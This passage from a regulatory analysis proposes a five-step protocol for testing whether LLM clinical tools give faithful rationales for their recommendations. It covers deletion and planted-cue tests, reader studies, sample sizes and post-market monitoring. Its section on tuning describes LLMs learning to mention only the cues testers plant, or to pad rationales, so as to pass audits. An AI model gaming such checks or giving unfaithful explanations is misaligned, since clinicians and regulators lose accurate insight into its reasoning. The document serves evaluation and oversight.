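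Disclaimers work better against a charge of omission. A clear warning that rationales may leave out decisive facts makes the general disclosure that section 201(n) might otherwise require, and it would help meet the European duty to disclose likely risks. But the warning could hurt the developer under Criterion 4, because admitting that the displayed reasons may not be the real ones would support the argument that doctors cannot review the basis for the recommendation.

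A specific warning would be more useful because it would lead the doctor to the colleague's note: "This tool may repeat treatment choices already recorded in the notes. Check whether another clinician has started this drug." But a developer could write this warning only after discovering the pattern, which requires the kind of testing that a general disclaimer lets developers avoid.

Gerke argues that companies must not use labelling as an excuse to sell a poorly designed device. She suggests that the FDA could require developers to show that users understand a device's risks and limitations from its label alone. She notes that the agency asked for similar evidence on Apple's heart-tracing app. For the drug A tool, the developer could show doctors the screen with the disclaimer and ask whether the hospital stay led to the recommendation. If most still answered yes, the disclaimer would have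 failed, and the developer should change the heading or remove the panel.

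## What validation should regulators require?

Regulators should ask for evidence that fits what the developer claims about an explanation. If the developer claims that a rationale shows what caused the recommendation, it should test the software on edited patient records. If it claims only that the rationale supports the recommendation, it should show that the facts are right, the sources are real and there are no dangerous omissions. For higher-risk tools, the developer should also run a study with clinicians to test whether the display helps them reject wrong advice.

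### What researchers and regulators have proposed

Bolla and colleagues propose combining the deletion and rewording tests described earlier with a third test, which measures how similar an LLM's explanations are across ten runs. No model did best on all three. Bolla and colleagues describe the tests as screening tools rather than certification, which seems right given how much redundancy and chance can distort deletion scores.

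In their repeated runs, models that answered the same question twice usually cited different concepts each time. The overlap score divides the number of shared concepts by the number of distinct concepts in the two lists, so two lists of five that share one concept score 1/9, or 0.11. The six models averaged between about 0.03 and 0.14. Different wording for the same concept may explain part of this. Even so, a developer cannot test one rationale per record and assume that doctors will see the same one.

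In their review of scoring tools, Jiang and colleagues argue that researchers should test faithfulness in a separate experiment, because a checklist can verify what a rationale states but not why the model stated it. They suggest extending deletion tests from exam questions to free-text diagnoses. They also propose a rubric that scores the visible quality of clinical reasoning from 1 to 5 in seven domains and flags safety-critical errors separately. They have not yet tested whether different raters would give the same scores.

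Other parts of the validation come from studies described earlier. Matton and colleagues repeat every version of a question 50 times, *SAE-Audit* compares cited passages with random ones, and Palod and colleagues offer a design for testing whether explanations help people reject wrong answers.

The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI lists five ways to confirm performance in clinical settings. According to Innolitics, these are tests on past patients' data, "shadow deployment" (running the software on live records without showing anyone the output), consultations with trained actors, clinicians' review of real cases, and prospective studies. Lenz notes that the FDA is still asking for advice on how large such studies should be.

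The five-step protocol below is a synthesis of these proposals, not an existing standard.

### Step one: state the claim

The developer states in one sentence what the clinician should understand from the explanation. For the drug A tool, that sentence might be "These facts led the software to recommend drug A" or "These facts support giving drug A". The developer uses the same claim in its regulatory submission, labelling and marketing, so that it cannot make a weaker claim to the regulator and a stronger one to hospitals.

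If most clinicians who see the display think the listed facts caused the recommendation, the regulator should treat the display as a causal claim, whatever the developer wrote.

A causal claim needs both step two and step three. A rationale could be right that the software relied on a recent hospital stay, even though the stay was another patient's.

### Step two: test whether the stated reasons drove the output

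The developer should test on real hospital records, which contain long notes, copied text and contradictory entries. Shadow deployment is one way to obtain them. If a tester removes a fact from a record, they have to remove every mention of it, and a clinician should confirm that the edited record still looks realistic.

Paired cases are especially useful because the tester knows how a sound tool should respond. Jiang and colleagues describe MamaBench, which contains 217 pairs of maternal and child health cases. The two cases in each pair differ in one detail that changes the correct diagnosis.

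The tester runs several versions of each record:

| Version of the record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Unaltered, many times | How often does the recommendation change by chance? |
| One cited fact removed | Is any single fact decisive? |
| Two cited facts removed | Was one fact standing in for another, as in the pancreatitis rule? |
| All cited facts removed | Did the stated reasons matter at all? |
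| Random text of similar length removed | Would any deletion have had the same effect? |
| Uncited notes removed, or a cue added | Did something undisclosed drive the recommendation? |

Removing five cited facts one at a time, in pairs and all together requires 5 + 10 + 1 = 16 edited records, about half of the 31 possible combinations.

The tester then subtracts the repeat rate. Suppose the tool recommends drug A in 19 of 20 runs on the unaltered record, and in 8 of 20 after the tester removes all the cited facts. Other recommendations rise from 5% of runs (the repeat rate) to 60%, so the net effect is 55 percentage points. Detecting smaller shifts takes more runs. A rise from one different recommendation in 20 to six in 20 would not be significant at the conventional 5% level (p ≈ 0.09). A tester who compares many versions will also see some large shifts by chance. The tester should therefore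 decide before starting how many runs to do and how large an effect must be to count.

Undisclosed influences are harder to find because a record may contain hundreds of uncited passages. A tester can remove half of them, see whether the recommendation changes, and keep halving the part that must contain the cause. Eight rounds can find one decisive passage among 256. Removing so much text might change the recommendation for other reasons, so the tester should confirm the result by deleting only the suspected passage. The search can also fail if two passages are each sufficient to produce the recommendation.

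The tester should therefore plant cues as well, such as a colleague's choice of treatment, an outdated diagnosis or a suggestion from the user. If a cue changes the recommendation but the rationale doesn't mention the cue, the rationale fails the test.

Asking the LLM what would change its recommendation is no substitute for these runs. Jiang and colleagues cite research by Zeng and colleagues, in which LLMs were often wrong about how they would respond to an altered prompt.

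### How many records are enough?

Suppose the tester finds no failures in 59 independent cases. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and the upper bound p solves

(1 − p)⁵⁹ = 0.05

which gives p = 4.95%. So the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar cases would fail. This is a one-sided bound, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would need 72 cases to fall below 5%.

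| Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures allowed | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 59 |
| 5% | 1 | 93 |
| 1% | 0 | 299 |

A small test that allows no failures often rejects good tools. A tool that fails in 1% of cases would pass the 59-case test only 55% of the time and the 93-case test 76% of the time. Developers who expect a few failures should plan for a larger sample.

The cases must also be independent. Ten edits of one patient's record count as one case, and 59 patients from a single hospital are weak evidence about other hospitals. When testers plant cues, only records where the cue changed the recommendation can show whether the tool discloses the cue. If that happens in one record in five, the tester needs about 295 records to get 59 useful ones.

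A developer could improve its score by hiding the rationale in difficult cases. The FDA describes a similar problem with software that rejects poor-quality images. If two skin disease detectors use the same diagnostic model, the one that discards more images may look more accurate because it has discarded the hard cases. The FDA recommends reporting how many cases the software drops and recalculating the results as if it had misdiagnosed all of them. A tester could treat missing rationales in the same way.

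### Step three: check the facts, the sources and what is missing

For a support claim, the tester checks that the cited source exists, that each quotation appears in that source or the patient's record, and that the source supports the statement that cites it. Patient facts must also be current. If a January note lists a penicillin allergy that a specialist rules out in March, a later rationale citing the January note would quote the record accurately but mislead the doctor.

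The tester should also check that the rationale preserves uncertainty, so that a "possible" pneumonia in the notes does not become a definite one in the rationale. Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Du and colleagues in which LLMs kept the original level of diagnostic uncertainty in fewer than half of cases.

To find omissions, clinicians first need to write down what a safe rationale must mention for each case, such as an allergy or poor kidney function. The percentage of items covered would be a poor score because it can hide dangerous omissions. Ismail and colleagues, whose work is also in that review, tested LLMs on five difficult scenarios. The models met 80% to 90% of the low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones. Jiang and colleagues propose that a dangerous omission should cap the score, however good the rest of the answer is. A rationale for drug A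 that leaves out a recorded allergy to it should fail even if every sentence is true.

Developers may want an LLM to mark the rationales. According to Innolitics, the FDA contemplates LLM judges in its discussion paper but expects them to be as independent of the developer as human judges. Raw agreement rates can overstate how reliable these judges are. Two judges who each pass 90% of rationales at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so 91% agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Regulators should ask for agreement figures that correct for chance. They should also have clinicians mark a sample of rationales, including some that the LLM passed.

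### Step four: test the display with clinicians

Tests on the software cannot show whether an explanation improves decisions. For that, every clinician in the reader study should see some correct recommendations and some wrong ones, without knowing which are which. The researchers randomly assign each clinician to one of three displays:

| Group | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|
| Explanation hidden | The recommendation alone |
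| Explanation shown | The recommendation with a rationale that passed step two |
| Unfaithful rationale | The same recommendation with an equally long rationale that cites true facts but omits what drove it |

Researchers can test whether the rationale helps by comparing the hidden and shown groups, and whether faithfulness affects clinicians' decisions by comparing the shown and unfaithful groups. The clinician experiments described earlier did not test the effect of faithfulness. The study should use past or simulated cases, because showing misleading rationales during real care could harm patients. Researchers should tell participants afterwards that some rationales were misleading.

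The main outcome is how often clinicians follow wrong advice. The researchers also need to count how often clinicians reject correct advice, because a display that made them distrust all advice would score very well on the main outcome alone.

Palod and colleagues gave every participant the same four problems and drew another four at random from a larger set. The shared problems made the groups easier to compare, and the random ones made the result depend less on a few examples. A clinical study could do the same, using records long enough that omissions are hard to spot.

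Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in wrong-advice following from 30% to 20%. The number of decisions they need in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This comes to 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 decisions.

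But one clinician's decisions tend to resemble each other, since some clinicians are more trusting than others. If each clinician makes m such decisions and any two have a correlation of ρ, the researchers must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 550 decisions, or 56 clinicians.

| Fall in wrong-advice following | Wrong recommendations per clinician | Clinicians per group |
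|---|---|---|
| 30% to 20% | 10 | 56 |
| 30% to 20% | 20 | 43 |
| 30% to 25% | 10 | About 240 |

The three groups would need 168 clinicians in total, or 56 each. If the researchers split the 5% error rate between the two planned comparisons, they would need 67 per group, or 201 in total. Doubling the number of cases each clinician reviews would only reduce the group size from 56 to 43, so adding cases helps less than adding clinicians. The earlier chest X-ray experiment gave each of its 220 physicians only two wrong recommendations. If the groups were equal, that is about 220 decisions per display, too few to reliably detect a ten-point fall like this one.

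The ten decisions in this calculation are all responses to wrong advice, so each clinician must judge 20 cases if half of the recommendations are wrong, or 100 if one in ten is wrong. The longer study is more realistic, because a tool that is wrong half the time will seem much worse than a real product. The formula also ignores differences between cases, so ten errors about antibiotics would be weak evidence about errors in cancer treatment.

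### Step five: retest after updates and monitor use

A tool can change after it passes all of these tests. US device rules already allow for this through predetermined change control plans. The law firm Knobbe Martens explains that such a plan describes what a developer will modify in an AI device and how it will assess the modifications. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the developer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. RAPS (2024) reported that the final guidance of December 2024 added a section on version control. The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

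A plan could also cover explanations. For example, a developer could commit to repeating steps two and three on both old and new records whenever it changes the LLM or its instructions, and to removing the causal claim if failures exceed an agreed limit.

The developer may not control the change, because many products use another company's LLM. Covington reports that the FDA is asking how contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect and respond to such updates. Innolitics suggested in 2024 that developers repeat a performance test every night. An accuracy test alone would miss an update that made the rationales less faithful, so the nightly set should include paired records, such as the drug A record with and without the colleague's note.

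Hospitals and developers can also monitor how often clinicians override the software, but the override rate is hard to interpret because it doesn't show whether the overridden recommendations were wrong. Suppose two hospitals each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and clinicians at each hospital override 60. Both hospitals would have a 6% override rate, even if clinicians at one overrode most of the wrong recommendations and clinicians at the other overrode only a few.

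| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 | 40 |

Both hospitals have an override rate of 6%, but clinicians catch 80% of the errors in Hospital 1 and only 20% in Hospital 2. To detect this difference, independent clinicians would have to review recommendations that the hospitals' own clinicians accepted. In a random sample of 300 accepted recommendations from each hospital, they would find, on average, about 3 errors at Hospital 1 and 13 at Hospital 2.

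Reviewers cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, so the developer should also rerun the software on edited records from a sample of real cases. This requires logging the model version and the record as the software read it. The FDA recommends recording the version used for each patient during a study, and developers could continue doing so in ordinary use.

Current rules do not guarantee any of this monitoring. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. But the FDA generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan for devices that go through the 510(k) process, according to its draft guidance. In that process, a developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA can require a plan as a condition of approval for the highest-risk devices or as a special control for a new type of device. In September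 2025 it asked for advice on monitoring AI devices, including what should trigger a reassessment and how to study human-AI interaction, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which advises developers, favours this because a study before launch tests only one version of the product and uses money the company has not yet earned. Lenz writes that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in practice. For explanations, the trade makes most sense for large reader studies of lower-risk tools. There is little reason to postpone step two, because developers can run it without patients and monitoring is poor at detecting plausible rationales that omit the real cause.

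### What existing practice already covers

Developers would not have to start from nothing, because each step extends something that regulators or researchers already use.

| Existing practice | What it covers | What the protocol adds |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reader studies | Clinicians' performance with and without the device | Groups that separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation |
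| Usability testing | Whether users find, understand and apply information | Whether the information about the software is true |
| DECIDE-AI | What to report about early clinical use | Which tests to run and what counts as failure |
| Predetermined change control plans | Planned changes and how to assess them | Faithfulness tests in the assessment |
| Performance monitoring plans | Changes in data, performance and users' behaviour | Review of accepted advice and reruns on edited records |

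DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline that an international group of experts published in 2022 for small, early studies of AI decision support with real patients. Its checklist covers the software version, errors, human factors, and how far users agreed with the recommendations. Those details would make a study of explanations much easier to interpret. But DECIDE-AI sets standards for reporting, not for the product, so a research team could complete the checklist without knowing whether any rationale was faithful. It would be most useful after step four, when a hospital first tries the tool in real care.

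The protocol would be stronger if it followed the study design recommendations in the FDA's draft guidance, which include fixing the analysis and success criteria in advance, hiding the test data from the model's developers, and basing conclusions on confidence limits instead of single estimates. A developer that reported "96% faithful" from 25 records would fall short of the last recommendation, because one failure in 25 gives a 95% upper bound of about 18% on the failure rate.

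### Scaling the demands to the risk

The FDA's discussion paper suggests matching the evidence to the risk, but Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence it would expect at each level of risk. For explanations, the evidence needed also depends on what the developer claims.

| | Limited harm if the advice is wrong | Serious harm if the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation claims only to give support | Steps one and three, repeated after updates | Add a reader study with the explanation shown and hidden, and monitoring |
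| Explanation claims to report the cause | Steps one to three, repeated after updates | All five steps, with a failure limit closer to 1% |

The drug A tool belongs in the right-hand column because the wrong antibiotic can kill a patient with pneumonia. If it keeps a caption such as "Why the software recommended drug A", it should go through all five steps.

Some tools, such as software that adds up and displays CURB-65 points, need much less testing. The tester only has to confirm that the display matches the calculation and that the inputs are right. For a heat map, the tester would cover parts of the image instead of deleting text, using more than one kind of cover.

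The FDA cannot require makers of software that falls outside device law to provide this evidence before sale. It could recommend steps one to three as a way to show, under Criterion 4, that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. Hospitals could also ask for the results before buying, which may be quicker than waiting for a rule.

### The cost

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Innolitics writes that requiring evidence before sale can bankrupt companies before they reach the market.

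Step two need not be expensive. Testing 100 records in 20 versions each, with 20 runs per version, takes 40,000 runs. At an assumed 10 cents a run, that costs $4,000. Paying clinicians to edit and check the records would probably cost more.

The reader study is a bigger burden. If 168 clinicians each judge 20 cases and spend ten minutes on each, the study takes 560 hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, their time costs $112,000, before the cost of recruiting them and preparing the cases. The protocol does not require the study from a small developer with a low-risk product because that is a lot for them to spend. Since a study of unfaithful rationales addresses a general question about clinicians, developers of similar tools could share one, and public research funders have a good reason to pay for it.

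A developer that finds step two too expensive can stop claiming that the system's stated rationale is the cause of its recommendation. The developer would still have to get the supporting facts right.

### Rationales tuned to pass the test

Once regulators publish a test, developers will train for it. An LLM could learn to mention the kinds of cue that testers plant and still omit others. It could also list every note in the record, which would include the decisive one but give the doctor almost no help in identifying it. Testers should therefore count both the influential facts that the rationale omits and the cited facts that had no effect, and should limit the rationale to a length that a doctor would read.

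Secret test records would help with the narrower kind of tuning. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering whether independent organisations could run tests and maintain the data. These organisations could replace some records and cues every year. Innolitics warns that public test questions may already be in LLMs' training data, which is another reason to keep the records secret.

No fixed test set will cover every case. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's concern that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional testing. Passing the test would therefore be evidence only about the kinds of records and cues the tester used, and developers should describe it that way. Tuning can still help doctors, for example if an LLM trained to disclose a colleague's choice does so reliably on new hospital records.

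### Choosing a threshold

No research establishes how faithful a rationale has to be, so the limits of 5% and 1% are only examples. Lenz points out a similar gap in the FDA's discussion paper, which does not explain how developers should set the requirements that their passing criteria would be based on.

A reader study could help regulators choose. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations a year, 3% are wrong, and 5% of its rationales are unfaithful. If the two problems are unrelated, 15 wrong recommendations a year come with an unfaithful rationale. If step four shows that such a rationale raises the rate at which doctors follow wrong advice by 10 percentage points, it leads to

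10,000 × 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1.5

extra wrong decisions a year. With unfaithful rationales half the time, the figure would be 15. A regulator could decide how many are acceptable given the harm each could do. The two problems may well occur together, however, because a hidden cue can cause both the wrong recommendation and the misleading rationale. The regulator should therefore measure faithfulness separately for wrong recommendations.

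Until those measurements exist, regulators could require developers to run the tests and publish the results, but hold off on setting a general pass mark. They could still act immediately on the worst cases, such as a tool whose explanations repeatedly omit the same decisive factor. Disclosure may not be enough in those cases, as the FDA's draft guidance warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not adequately control it.

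### If developers remove their explanations

Some developers will remove the rationale instead of testing it. Patients lose something only if the rationale was helping, which the comparison between the hidden and shown groups measures directly. If doctors do equally well without the rationale, the regulator should allow developers to remove it.

If doctors do worse without it, the regulator can ask for a replacement that is easier to verify, such as the fixed list of allergies, kidney function and current medicines suggested earlier. Step three would apply to that list, but step two would not, because the list is not presented as the software's reasons.
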